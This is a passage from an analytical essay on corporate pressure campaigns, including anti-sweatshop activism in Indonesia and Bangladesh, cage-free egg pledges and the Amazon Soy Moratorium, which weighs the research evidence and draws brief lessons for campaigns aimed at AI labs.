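Nike, Reebok and Adidas all bought shoes from contractors in Indonesia. Jeff Ballinger, an American activist, had studied Nike's factories there, and from 1992 his findings reached magazines and then national television. At the same time, the US government was threatening to end Indonesia's tariff privileges over its treatment of workers, and the Indonesian government responded by doubling the minimum wage in real terms. Any study of the campaigns has to separate their effects from those of the US threat.

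Harrison and Scorse used the government's annual survey of factories, which covers nearly every manufacturer with more than 20 workers. The minimum wage applied to every industry, while the activists concentrated on textiles, clothing and footwear. So the economists compared how much pay rose in the industries that activists targeted with how much it rose elsewhere. Their 2005 article gives these averages for unskilled workers in exporting plants, in 1996 dollars a year:

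| Exporting plants | 1990 | 1996 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles, clothing and footwear | 623 | 886 | 263 |
| Other industries | 824 | 905 | 81 |

The extra $182 is a first estimate of the campaigns' effect, but it could also reflect how far below the new minimum clothing workers started. The economists therefore adjusted for that gap and for each plant's size, productivity and workers' education. They also compared exporting and foreign-owned clothing and shoe plants in the districts where activists had concentrated with similar plants in other districts. Real wages rose 20 to 25% more in the activists' districts. Skilled workers in those plants got no such increase, so a general boom in the shoe trade is an unlikely explanation.

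In their 2004 draft, they also looked at what caused the extra wage rise. Exporting clothing and shoe plants raised wages by almost the full gap between old pay and the new minimum, while the average plant raised them by about half of it. This greater compliance with the minimum-wage law explained all of the extra rise. In effect, Nike's critics had replaced a $50 fine with a penalty that owners cared about. The campaigns might have achieved much less if the government hadn't raised the minimum.

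The gains did not extend beyond the brands' influence. Wages in clothing and shoe plants that sold only within Indonesia rose more slowly than those in other domestic plants, and very small plants that exported did not benefit either.

*Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), the final version of the study, also found that plants in the targeted group invested less and made lower profits, and that the smaller ones were more likely to close. It found no significant effect on the number of jobs. In the draft, by contrast, the large exporting clothing and shoe plants closed more often, by 4 to 5 percentage points a year when about 10% of all plants closed annually. The surviving plants made up for the lost jobs by hiring.

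Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti‐sweatshop activism on employment*, reanalysed the Indonesian data and reached a different conclusion about jobs. He thought the targeted plants and the comparison plants had been too different to begin with, so he used synthetic control, which builds a comparison group by weighting other plants until their past employment matches that of the targeted plants. He estimated that employment at the targeted plants was 29.8% lower than it would have been without the activism, as Mahmood and Powell (2024) report in *No Sweat?*.

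Part of this dispute is about which job losses to attribute to the campaigns. Harrison and Scorse agree that the higher minimum wage destroyed jobs, and they look for any further loss from activism. Makioka also counts the jobs that disappeared because activists made plants obey the minimum wage. If the campaigns made owners obey, it seems fair to attribute those losses to them, just as it is fair to credit them with the raises. But that explains only part of the gap, and there is also a substantive disagreement about the choice of comparison group. The evidence that wages rose is stronger than the evidence that they rose without job losses.

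Nike could also afford higher wages at its contractors. Its share of the world footwear market grew by almost half in the 1990s, so the contractors were hiring while wages rose. Harrison and Scorse warned in 2005 that the gains could be temporary, since Nike was already moving production to China, Vietnam and Cambodia. They expected campaigns to work less well in industries with thin margins and no well-known brands. Mahmood and Powell, who criticize the campaigns, cite a study of Costa Rica, where multinationals imposed standards on their suppliers' pay and conditions. Employment at the suppliers fell substantially, and in the study's model most low-wage workers ended up worse off.

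### Universities against Russell Athletic

Shoppers are hard to organise because there are millions of them. The student group United Students Against Sweatshops focused on universities, which were easier to reach. American universities license clothing companies to print their names and crests on sweatshirts, and students can take complaints about the sweatshirts directly to the university president.

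Russell Athletic, a sportswear company, had closed a factory in Honduras after efforts to unionise its 1,300 workers. In 2009 the students asked universities to cut their ties with Russell unless it reopened the plant. More than 75 major universities pledged to do so, and within a year Russell gave in. Soule estimates that Fruit of the Loom, Russell's parent company, lost $50 million in sales that year.

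In Johnston's terms, the students had found targets with a very low ask cost, since a university that drops Russell can get its sweatshirts from another company. Russell, however, can get the right to print a university's name only from that university. Losing one university would hardly have hurt Russell, but the pledges added up. Russell could also reverse its decision itself, so the pressure did not have to pass through a contractor.

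The tactics that won over the first universities did not win over the rest. Briscoe, Gupta and Anner (2016), in *For activists, disruption gains attention, but education changes minds*, interviewed activists and administrators at universities the students had targeted and at others they hadn't. The students began with protests and sit-ins, expecting other universities to give in before they were targeted too. A few of the targeted universities dropped Russell, but administrators elsewhere saw this as caving in to intimidation and did not want to do the same. Then the students brought workers from the closed factory to a limited number of campuses to describe what had happened to them. Universities joined in large numbers, including many that no activist had approached.

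Briscoe and colleagues conclude that evidence spreads a change to other organisations better than disruption does. I'd trust

 the finding about the untargeted universities more than the explanation for it. The sit-ins came first, so they may have prepared the ground for the tour, as the researchers themselves allow. An administrator also has every reason to tell an interviewer that testimony persuaded him and that students shouting outside his office did not.

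Licences give campaigners limited leverage, however. Clothing with university names on it made up only about 2% of the American industry, and a company that sold little on campus could ignore the campaign.

### Rana Plaza and the Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Campaigners searched the rubble for labels to find out which brands had bought clothes made there. Within weeks, brands began to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, and more than 200 eventually joined. A group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up a separate scheme.

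The Accord dealt with several weak points in the chain from brand to factory. Independent engineers inspected the buildings and published what they found. Every signatory had to stop buying from a factory that refused repairs, so an owner who defied one signatory lost the business of all of them. The brands also had to agree prices and terms that let factories afford the repairs. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and did so against two companies, one of which settled for $2.3 million in January 2018.

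Inspectors covered about 1,600 factories. By the Accord's own count, owners had fixed about 90% of the original hazards when its Bangladesh office closed in 2020. A national council of brands, factory owners and unions then took over the inspections. Brands signed a successor, the International Accord, in 2021 and renewed it in 2023. A similar programme had started in Pakistan by then.

*Multinational enforcement of labor law* (Boudreau, 2021) gives better evidence that buyers can cause such improvements. In this experiment, 29 multinational retail and clothing companies enforced a legal requirement for worker safety committees at a randomly chosen group of factories, out of 84 in Bangladesh. Those factories complied with the law more than the others did and scored better on measures of safety. Because they were chosen at random, their owners' good intentions can't explain the difference.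 However, a safety committee costs much less than a structural repair such as a new staircase, so the result may not apply to more expensive improvements.

The effect on jobs is again disputed. In *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, Grier and colleagues (2023, cited in Mahmood and Powell) apply the synthetic-control method to the whole country. They estimate that the reaction to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017 than it would otherwise have had. The shortfall in workers includes jobs that were never created as well as jobs that were lost. The estimates also cover everything that followed the collapse, including bad publicity and a 77% rise in the garment industry's minimum wage later in 2013, so the Accord alone can't be blamed for the whole shortfall. Some of the missing factories were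 presumably too dangerous for anyone to work in.

### Can the target identify, change or replace its supplier?

Before choosing a downstream company, campaigners can ask whether it is able to identify the supplier doing the harm, change what that supplier does, or replace it. The answers should guide what they demand as well as which company they target.

A company that doesn't know who made its goods can't tell whether it is keeping a promise to buy only from decent factories, so a better first demand is that it find out and publish a list of its suppliers. Identifying the supplier is easier for a bank that rents an AI model, because the supplier's name is on the invoice.

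A downstream firm that can identify its supplier but can't change or replace it is a poor target, however famous the firm is. The firm can apologise, and perhaps put out a statement, but the supplier has no reason to act on either.

A company that can replace its supplier but is too small to change the supplier's behaviour needs to act with others. Each university was in this position with Russell. The pledges worked because there were many of them and because Russell could keep its licences by reopening the factory. If the universities had simply left, the workers would have gained nothing. Three years before the Russell campaign, the same kind of conditional threat had helped McDonald's persuade the traders who supplied its soy to change.

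By contrast, some companies depend on their supplier and can't credibly threaten to leave. They may still get a change by paying for it, as the brands in Bangladesh had promised to do, so campaigners should ask them to fund the change or offer a longer contract instead of boycotting the supplier. Where a company can both pay and threaten to leave, as Nike could in Indonesia, campaigners should also ask for commitments about what happens afterwards. Otherwise a brand could win higher wages from a factory and then move its orders to a cheaper country, which would keep its promise but leave the workers without jobs.

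## Leaders and laggards: what the cage-free campaigns show

The anti-sweatshop campaigners mostly targeted famous brands from the start. American campaigners against battery cages, which are too small for a hen to spread her wings, worked up to famous brands over about ten years. They started with universities and with companies that wanted a reputation for treating animals well, then moved on to caterers, and won over McDonald's only in 2015.

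More than 3,400 companies worldwide have promised to buy only cage-free eggs, according to Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025), and the share of American hens outside cages has risen from 10% to 46%. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for many of the campaigns, so it benefits if they look successful.

### From easy wins to famous names

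Before 2005, American animal-welfare groups largely ignored farm animals. Over the next six years, the Humane Society of the United States persuaded a few companies, such as Whole Foods and Unilever, to promise to go fully cage-free, according to Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* Burger King and IHOP agreed to make 2 to 5% of their eggs cage-free. Students got universities to switch, starting with prominent ones like Stanford.

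Whole Foods was a practice leader, so its promise was easy to win and probably put little pressure on Burger King. But the early wins led egg producers to build some cage-free capacity to supply the new customers, and the campus campaigns trained activists who later ran the corporate campaigns.

In 2011 the Humane Society and the egg producers' trade association agreed to lobby together for a national law requiring larger, "enriched" cages. Meanwhile, the Humane Society's company campaigns concentrated on gestation crates, which confine pregnant pigs, and more than 60 food companies promised to stop buying from farms that used them. Congress refused to pass the egg law after the pork and beef industries lobbied against it, and the agreement collapsed in 2014.

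Most of the major farm-animal groups then agreed, for the first time, to press companies on a single issue. They worked through the food industry one sector at a time, so that each company would see its own competitors signing:

| When | Who promised to go cage-free |
|---|---|
| Early 2015 | The caterers Aramark, Sodexo and Compass |
| September 2015 | McDonald's, for North America |
| The following months | Taco Bell, Wendy's and other fast-food chains |
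| 2016 | Safeway, Kroger, Albertsons and Walmart, then the rest of the 25 largest grocers and most of the largest food manufacturers |

The US Department of Agriculture estimated that these promises would cover about 225 million hens, or 70% of the non-organic flock. Open Philanthropy calls the McDonald's promise a "critical domino". Its $3 million in grants paid for the larger campaigns of 2016, including those against the grocers, which had become the laggards.

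Open Philanthropy is confident that the companies wouldn't have acted without the campaigners, but it admits that much or all of the later success may have been inevitable after the early promises, which were won without its funding. Companies also faced other pressures. A California law that effectively banned the sale of eggs from battery cages came into force in January 2015, and McDonald's had just put the head of its British business, where campaigners had already made progress, in charge of the whole company.

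Still, McDonald's had not been moving steadily towards cage-free eggs. In March 2015, according to *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* (Šimčikas, 2019), a coalition it backed published a report largely endorsing enriched cages. Six months later, the company promised to switch entirely to cage-free eggs.

### Why food-service companies conceded early

Aramark, Sodexo and Compass, which run canteens for universities, offices and other institutions, all conceded to the cage-free campaigns months before McDonald's did. Few of the people who eat there could name the caterer, which would seem to make these companies poor targets. Similar obscurity protected the sportswear maker Tultex from the sweatshop campaigns.

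The caterers' direct customers were easier to reach than the diners. Students had spent a decade persuading universities to go cage-free, and the universities that promised to do so needed caterers that could supply cage-free eggs. Activists also protested at the campuses the caterers served. A caterer that loses a university loses thousands of meals a day, whereas McDonald's loses only a few dollars when a shopper gives up a burger.

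The caterers' size made them worth the effort. Shanker (2015), in *How the Humane Society convinced nearly 100 food companies*, reports that Aramark expected to buy 230 million eggs that year, about as many as 900,000 Americans would eat. The Humane Society's preferred study estimated that a cage-free egg cost about a penny more. By that estimate, switching all of Aramark's eggs would have cost at most $2.3 million a year. Aramark didn't disclose the real figure, but its head of public affairs, Tod MacKenzie, called the premium "hefty".

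Personal contact also helped. MacKenzie had worked with the Humane Society on animal-welfare policies in an earlier job at the company that owns IHOP. Sodexo had promised in 2012 to switch its whole eggs to cage-free, and in 2015 it added the liquid eggs that cooks buy in bulk. Shanker describes a campaign of polite emails to chief executives, while Open Philanthropy lists the caterers among the companies that gave in after campaigns. Both accounts can be right if the emails worked partly because companies expected a campaign if they refused. Many companies signed after the campaigners had shown them the campaign plan.

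Nobody has measured how much each of these factors mattered. But the caterers gave in early, which shows that campaigners can pressure a company that has no consumer brand if its customers are institutions that activists can organise and that can buy elsewhere. Campaigners would have much less leverage over a supplier whose customers cannot switch.

### Carrefour and its competitors

The American groups then took the method abroad. In 2016, The Humane League founded the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal-welfare groups. That September its chief negotiator, Aaron Ross, met executives of Carrefour, one of France's two largest retailers. He told them that if Carrefour refused to go cage-free, protesters in chicken costumes would appear at its headquarters and shops, and the alliance would try to make the brand synonymous with cruelty to animals.

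They couldn't agree on a deadline, and Ross left disappointed. But Carrefour kept negotiating and promised a few months later to go fully cage-free in France. L214, a well-known French group, took part in the talks, and its involvement showed that the alliance could mount a serious campaign there. According to Open Philanthropy, France's five largest retailers had all made the same promise within months.

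The other retailers could expect campaigners to approach them, because the alliance uses each company's promise to press its competitors. In the formula for a target's value, a win against Carrefour raised P, the chance that the next retailer would agree, and lowered R, the cost of persuading it. This resembles spillover but isn't spillover in the strict sense, and the French case doesn't show how many companies changed without any approach from campaigners.

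Some later wins took little effort. A Turkish group in the alliance got its first few commitments with some emails and a conversation or two. It also won over CarrefourSA, a large Turkish retailer, with help from Carrefour's French offices, and Carrefour's Taiwanese branch became the first supermarket in Asia to commit. A multinational can therefore spread a change across borders.

The method works less well where there is no large buyer like Carrefour to target first. In India many small firms produce eggs, and people buy a lot of them through informal markets, so no single company's pledge covers much of the trade. In some countries law or custom makes public protest against a large company nearly impossible, which weakens campaigners' leverage when they meet with companies.

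### Three ways a concession can spread

One company's concession can make others more likely to follow in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse because they often happen together.

| Mechanism | What changes for the next company | Which companies should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The practice looks normal, and agreeing no longer looks weak | Companies that respect or compete with the first one, including some that campaigners couldn't hurt |
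| Fear of being next | Resisting looks more expensive (C rises) | Companies that campaigners could hurt |
| Cheaper supply | Agreeing costs less (A falls) | Any company that can buy from the same producers |

The best evidence for imitation comes from a different campaign, which sought benefits for employees' same-sex partners at large American companies. Briscoe and Safford (2008), in *The Nixon-in-China Effect*, found that the practice spread further after companies known for resisting activists adopted it. Competitors may conclude that an idea has merit when a resistant company adopts it, but they learn little when the company always gives in to activists.

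They could also conclude that the activists have become dangerous, so Briscoe and Safford's result doesn't entirely rule out fear as an explanation. The Russell Athletic campaign counts somewhat against fear, since the workers' testimony won over far more universities than the sit-ins did. Briscoe and colleagues think evidence such as this testimony helps managers make a business case for the change, for example that it will protect their reputation or help with recruitment. But universities don't compete quite as grocers do, and a grocer might copy a rival even if it thought the rival had surrendered to bullying.

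Amer and Bonardi (2023), in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*, find signs that fear of activist attacks leads some companies to improve. They compared environmental scores for Britain's 350 largest listed companies with records of activists' criticisms and boycotts. Two years after activists attacked at least one other company in an industry, companies in the middle third of that industry for environmental performance had raised their scores by 5.8 points out of 100. Companies in the top and bottom thirds didn't respond measurably.

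Their explanation is that a middling company can improve its image enough to avoid an attack. A laggard's first improvement wouldn't convince anyone, and a company with an excellent record would only attract more attention by improving it. The top third were in fact 4.1 times as likely to be attacked as the bottom third. Amer and Bonardi doubt that the middling companies were imitating the attacked one, because it hadn't improved first, but they could still have been copying some other company. The result for the bottom third is also shaky because it rests on only 50 companies.

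A narrower study, *Responding to public and private politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2009), also found that pressure on one company can change others. Companies were more likely to disclose their climate strategies after shareholders had filed resolutions against others in their industry. Disclosure costs little, so that finding may not apply to a change as expensive as rebuilding barns.

None of these studies can test the cheaper-supply mechanism, which depends on the product. It probably mattered for eggs, because producers who built barns to supply 5% of a chain's eggs could use the equipment and experience for the next order. But large promises can also make supply scarcer for a while. In 2019 Šimčikas cited an estimate that American cage-free production would have to grow three times as fast to meet the promises companies had already made. No one seems to have measured how much the McDonald's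 promise changed the price Wendy's later paid.

The McDonald's promise fits all three mechanisms. McDonald's was famous and had recently backed enriched cages, so its change of position carried weight. It bought enough eggs to change what producers built. Once it agreed, the campaigners had time to turn to Taco Bell. The order of events alone can't show which mechanism mattered most.

However, the differences matter to a campaigner choosing the next target. If companies change mainly by imitating others, winning over one reluctant company that others respect matters more than winning over several willing ones. If they change mainly out of fear, campaigners should publicise each victory and move on quickly. If they change mainly because supply grows, campaigners should start with the biggest buyer they can win. Amer and Bonardi's finding is also a reason to press laggards directly, because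 the companies with the worst records are unlikely to change just from watching a competitor suffer.

### Why campaigners praised partial steps

Campaigners publicly thanked companies for promises they thought were far too small. When the drive-in chain Sonic said in 2011 that it aimed to make 5% of its eggs cage-free, the Humane Society went to a shareholders' meeting to thank it. Dunkin' Donuts got credit for its 5%, and got credit again in 2015 when it planned to reach 10%. Campaigners also filed shareholder proposals that simply thanked companies, and praised new policies in trade magazine advertisements that competitors would see.

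Johnston gives the reasoning in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*. Mercy for Animals, an American animal-welfare group, "commended" the fried-chicken chain Popeyes for promising better conditions for the chickens it sells. The group was telling Popeyes and its rivals that companies which got ahead on animal welfare would be better off than those which didn't, though it surely didn't think Popeyes had stopped all cruelty in its supply chain. If it had answered with a bigger demand, the companies would have learned that campaigners punish them even for progress.

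Companies have some reason to worry that improving will make them targets, as Baron and Diermeier's theory predicts. King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found that companies which promote themselves as socially responsible are more likely to be targeted. A manager who notices this may decide that doing nothing is safer. Praise makes it a little more credible that campaigners will leave a company alone for now, because a group looks foolish if it attacks a company it has just thanked.

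But praise can also let a company off too easily. Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024), in *Ripple effects*, studied companies' dealings with 136 American environmental groups and found that working with one group reduced the pressure from others too. Praise is weaker than a partnership, but it could have a similar effect. If a respected group praises a meaningless promise, other groups may struggle to get their complaints heard.

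So it matters what the partial step consists of. A restaurant chain can't buy 5% cage-free eggs unless somebody builds a barn, and the barn makes the next 5% easier. An AI lab takes a similar step when it hires staff to test its models for dangerous abilities, but not when it only announces its concern. Johnston wrote his argument in response to advertisements that attacked labs' safety policies and quoted lab leaders' warnings about AI. Campaigners still disagree about whether to press the labs that talk most about safety.

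### Radical groups and moderate ones

One reply to Johnston was that campaigners need to both praise and attack companies, because extreme groups make moderate ones look reasonable. Sociologists call this the positive radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, some participants read about an animal-rights group that held peaceful marches. Others read that the group blocked traffic, threw animal blood over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second group that held peaceful demonstrations for better treatment of farm animals.

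People who had read about the violent tactics liked the moderate group more and the radical group less. Average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in this experiment and, on a different scale, from 69.3 to 73.2 in a second experiment about climate groups. Both increases are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. The radical group's tactics caused the effect, and its aims made little difference.

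Other evidence is mixed. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports a survey of 1,415 people in Britain, in which greater awareness of Just Stop Oil, a group known for disruptive climate protests, was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth. However, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no such benefit for a moderate group. It also found that extreme protests reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, which is bad for moderates even if people like them more.

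Simpson and colleagues' participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to see, and they had no business interests at stake. Grandy and Hiatt (2024) note that few studies have examined how simultaneous tactics combine to affect companies. According to the Rotman School of Management, 500 large American companies formed 357 partnerships with environmental groups between 1988 and 2012, more often with groups that wanted reform than with those that wanted a new system. This fits the idea that companies turn to moderates, but it doesn't show that radicals caused them to do so.

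Johnston replied that even if a radical group helps moderates by making extreme demands about animals in general, it doesn't follow that attacking the moderates' own reform will help that reform. In his experience as a campaigner, when groups such as PETA (People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals) called cage-free eggs a scam, they only strengthened the myth that the change was meaningless. The experiments didn't test such attacks, and the commenter who had raised the objection withdrew it.

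### Chicken-years per dollar

Animal-welfare funders often justify these campaigns with Šimčikas's 2019 estimate for the research group Rethink Priorities. He estimated that each dollar spent on company campaigns from 2005 through 2018 would affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life. For example, moving 12 hens out of cages for ten years would affect 120 years of chicken life.

He started with the number of animals used each year by companies that had made promises, and subtracted the hens that laws or existing demand would have made cage-free anyway. That left 240 to 390 million hens. He then guessed what share of the promises companies would keep without further pressure, and how many years the change would last. Finally, he divided by the cost of the campaigns, including undercover investigations and research.

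Most of these numbers are ranges that he was 90% confident contained the true figure. He expected companies to deliver 48 to 84% of what they had promised for hens and 1 to 94% for broilers, which are chickens raised for meat. His estimate of how long the effect would last, 4 to 36 years, was even more of a guess. A campaign that brings a change forward by 4 years achieves a ninth as much as one that brings it forward by 36.

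The estimate leaves out volunteers' time and the costs of lobbying for laws and enforcing companies' commitments. Leaving out enforcement is a serious omission, because companies had fulfilled only about half of all cage-free commitments by September 2025. The estimate also averages over all past spending, including the campaigns that won commitments from McDonald's and Walmart, whereas an extra dollar today would go towards smaller or more resistant companies.

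Later estimates are also uncertain. In a comment on *Prioritising animal welfare over global health*, Šimčikas said that a newer and more detailed estimate, whose calculation he couldn't publish, put the result for 2019 and 2020 at 65 chicken-years per dollar, and that the 2016 to 2018 figure was about two and a half times higher. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, updated in September 2025, gives 12 to 160 hen-years per dollar for egg campaigns and 0.2 to 90 chicken-years per dollar for broiler campaigns, and warns that some of its figures are probably out of date. Even 12 hen-years per dollar is good value for a donor who cares about hens, but campaigners in other fields can't assume that their money will achieve as much.

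### One cheap ask that suited every company

The cage-free campaigners asked every company for the same thing. Before they agreed to focus on cages, different groups made different demands, and companies could reasonably complain that satisfying one group wouldn't satisfy the others. AI safety groups still make demands ranging from a published policy to a halt in training.

The change also cost companies little, and they had a long time to make it. Over 40% of cage-free promises had a 2025 deadline, which gave a company that signed in 2015 or 2016 nine or ten years to find suppliers. A grocer that moved before its rivals risked paying a little more per egg, and once they had all signed, none could undercut the others by much. By contrast, a lab that delays a model gets little relief if its rivals make a similar promise later, because the model may be obsolete by then.

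The groups that ran cage-free campaigns used the same methods for broiler chickens, often on the same kinds of company, but asked for a package of changes that included slower-growing breeds. By early 2024 the Open Wing Alliance had won just over 600 commitments for broilers, compared with more than 2,500 for hens. Campaigners had hoped their earlier work on eggs would help more than it did. Broiler campaigns started later, which explains part of the gap, but Animal Charity Evaluators also points out that the broiler standards are harder to explain to the public and harder to check than the absence of a cage.

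Animal Charity Evaluators expects campaigns to be weaker where a few producers control most of the supply, because they can resist together, and where the government considers the product strategically important. This expectation rests partly on theory and expert opinion, but both conditions fit advanced AI much better than they fit eggs. The nearest thing to a cage-free promise in AI is a published safety framework, since every lab could write one without going bankrupt. But a visitor can't see whether a lab has followed its own policy as easily as they can see whether a barn's hens are in cages.

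## Chokepoints: what the deforestation campaigns show

Powerful producers may be able to resist a campaign together, but market concentration helped campaigners in the Brazilian Amazon because the few powerful companies there were buyers. Thousands of farmers grew soy, and nearly all sold it to the same handful of grain traders. By refusing to buy soy from freshly cleared land, those traders could influence far more farms than campaigners could reach one by one.

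### How Greenpeace reached the grain traders

The Amazon lost more than 27,000 square kilometres of forest in 2003–04, according to Mongabay's *Amazon Soy Moratorium* (2017). In May 2004 protesters gathered at Cargill's new grain terminal in the river port of Santarém. Cargill was the largest American grain trader, but few European shoppers had heard of it. Two years later the environmental group Greenpeace targeted a company that those shoppers knew well.

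Greenpeace's *Eating up the Amazon*, published in April 2006, linked rainforest clearing to McDonald's through soy. Cargill bought the soy, which went into chicken feed, and its poultry business, Sun Valley, produced half of the chicken McDonald's used in Europe. Greenpeace acknowledged that most other European fast-food chains were probably selling the same thing, but it concentrated on the most exposed brand, much as anti-sweatshop campaigners had.

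Cargill (2006) replied that soy occupied less than 0.6% of the land in the Amazon biome, the region where rainforest naturally grows. The biome is so large that this was compatible with Greenpeace's figure of 1.2 million hectares of soy, but it didn't show how much of the new soy was replacing forest. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) later reported that nearly a third of the new fields were replacing forest directly.

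McDonald's agreed within months. It already had a policy against buying beef from deforested parts of the Amazon, and its public statement, *Greenpeace Report* (Van Bergen and Vigio, 2006), called it "only logical" to treat soy the same way. McDonald's and other European food retailers then joined Greenpeace in pressing the traders. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Greenpeace and McDonald’s Team Up on Rainforest Project* (2007), Cargill gave in first and then persuaded Brazil's other big soy distributors.

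By 25 July 2006, Cargill, ADM, Bunge, Louis Dreyfus and the Brazilian company Amaggi had agreed to a two-year ban on buying soy from newly deforested Amazon land (IEMA, *Soya traders agree to a moratorium on Amazon deforestation following customer pressure*, 2006). The parties repeatedly renewed this Amazon Soy Moratorium and extended it indefinitely in 2016. They also moved the cut-off date to July 2008 to match Brazil's revised forest law.

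In Johnston's terms, the traders had a low ask cost and a high campaign cost. Farmers had between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of already cleared land, mostly cleared for cattle, so they could keep expanding without clearing more forest. Soy production in the Amazon rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to Bren School's *Decade-long Amazon Soy Moratorium*. Cargill, ADM and Bunge ran more than three-quarters of Europe's soy crushing, by Greenpeace's count, so they could hardly ignore their European customers.

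### How a few buyers bound thousands of farms

The traders signed the Soy Moratorium through their two trade associations, ABIOVE and ANEC, whose members bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy, so no member could buy from farmers that another had turned away.

About 10% of the trade was still outside the pact. In the pact's first decade or so, soy planted in breach of the rules made up only 1.4% of the region's crop, so the remaining buyers could in principle have bought all of it. The traders in the pact discouraged this by refusing a farm's whole crop, not just the soy from the field planted in breach.

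Suppose a farmer grows soy on 1,000 hectares, clears another 100 hectares of forest, and can sell to an outside buyer who pays 10% less than the traders (all figures are invented). If the traders refuse only the soy from the new field, the farmer earns as much as 1,090 hectares would bring in at full price. If they refuse all of the farmer's soy, the whole crop sells at the lower price and brings in as much as 990 hectares would at full price, which is less than the farmer earned before paying to clear the forest.

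The pact also reduced the value of cleared land to people who never meant to grow soy. Ranchers and speculators often clear forest hoping to sell the land to a soy farmer later. The pact barred the main traders from buying soy grown on that land, however many times the land was sold. Under Brazilian law, an owner can often bring an illegal clearing into compliance afterwards. Rausch and colleagues think this made the pact a stronger deterrent than the law.

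All of this depended on being able to see which farms had broken the rules. A working group of traders, environmental groups and government agencies checked them every year, in four steps:

1. It commissioned satellite maps of soy fields in the areas that grew most of the crop. These areas held 98% of the soy in 2018/19, according to Rausch, in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*.
2. It compared the maps with the government's satellite record of deforestation, looking for soy on clearings larger than 25 hectares.
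3. It used a public registry of rural properties to find out whose farm each field was on, and sent people to visit some of them.
4. It gave the traders a list of farms they could not buy from, and independent auditors checked the traders' purchases against the list.

Greenpeace sat in the working group, so it didn't have to rely on the traders' claims. But a farmer could clear less than 25 hectares at a time without showing up in the check.

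### What the moratorium saved

Holly Gibbs of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and her colleagues published the first widely cited measurement in *Science* in 2015. They found that about 30% of soy expansion came through deforestation before the agreement and about 1% afterwards, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015).

This measurement shows that farmers followed the rule, but not how much forest the rule saved. If soy farmers buy old pasture and the ranchers who sold it clear forest somewhere else, the soy share of deforestation can fall to zero while the same amount of forest is cleared. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the moratorium's effect from the effects of other changes around 2006.

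Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020) addressed both problems in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*. They measured all deforestation, whatever replaced the trees, and used a method called triple differences. The moratorium began in 2006, applied only to the Amazon biome and mattered most on land where soy can grow. So they compared deforestation before and after 2006, in the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, and on land suitable and unsuitable for soy.

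After 2006, when the soy moratorium began, the yearly deforestation rate on soy-suitable land in the Amazon fell by 0.98 percentage points more than on unsuitable land nearby. Some of that might have come from something that affected soy everywhere, such as its price. In the Cerrado, where the moratorium didn't apply, the same comparison gave 0.42 points. The difference is 0.56 points, and the full model, which estimates everything together, gives 0.66.

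Deforestation on soy-suitable Amazon land was about 1.1% a year, so without the moratorium it would have been nearly 1.8%. Heilmayr and colleagues estimate that the moratorium reduced deforestation by 35%, or 18,000 square kilometres over ten years, though the true figure could be anywhere from 9,000 to 27,000 square kilometres.

Government policy makes it harder to tell how much the moratorium reduced deforestation. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, and the fall began two years before the moratorium. In those years the government created reserves, raised penalties, restricted loans to farmers who broke forest rules and blacklisted the municipalities with the most deforestation. Many of these measures covered a larger area than the moratorium, including part of the Cerrado, which let Heilmayr and colleagues separate the effect of government policy from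 that of the moratorium. They estimate that the moratorium accounts for only a quarter of the fall in the deforestation rate on soy-suitable Amazon land between 2002 and 2016.

Even that quarter depended on the government. In Mato Grosso, Brazil's biggest soy-growing state, deforestation fell most where the working group checked for breaches and farmers had also entered their land in the public registry. Where neither was true, the moratorium made no detectable difference. Registration also made no detectable difference outside the area the moratorium covered. So the traders' refusal helped make the government's registry effective, and the traders could use the registry to identify which farmers to refuse.

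Soy growers reject the whole finding. In 2026 their national association, Aprosoja, gave Brazil's Supreme Court a study concluding that the pact hadn't reduced deforestation, though academics disputed the study (Barros 2026, *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF*). Heilmayr and colleagues have the stronger case, because their result held when they tested it against the government's main policies.

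### Where the harm went instead

Leakage is harm that moves to companies or places outside a commitment. A soy farmer who can't clear forest in the Amazon might clear savanna in the Cerrado. That would also make the pact look more effective than it was, because the researchers used the Cerrado as their comparison group. If the pact prevented ten clearings in the Amazon and caused ten in the Cerrado, the total would be the same, but the gap between the regions would have widened by twenty.

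Heilmayr and colleagues looked for displaced clearing and found little sign of it. But in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation in Brazil* (2022), Villoria, Garrett and colleagues used an economic model of the soy trade to estimate that clearing elsewhere in Brazil offsets 43 to 50% of the forest such policies save. Rausch and colleagues accept that some of the pressure to clear land may have moved to the Cerrado. If Villoria's range applied to the 18,000 square kilometres saved, the net saving would still be about 9,000 to 10,000 square kilometres.

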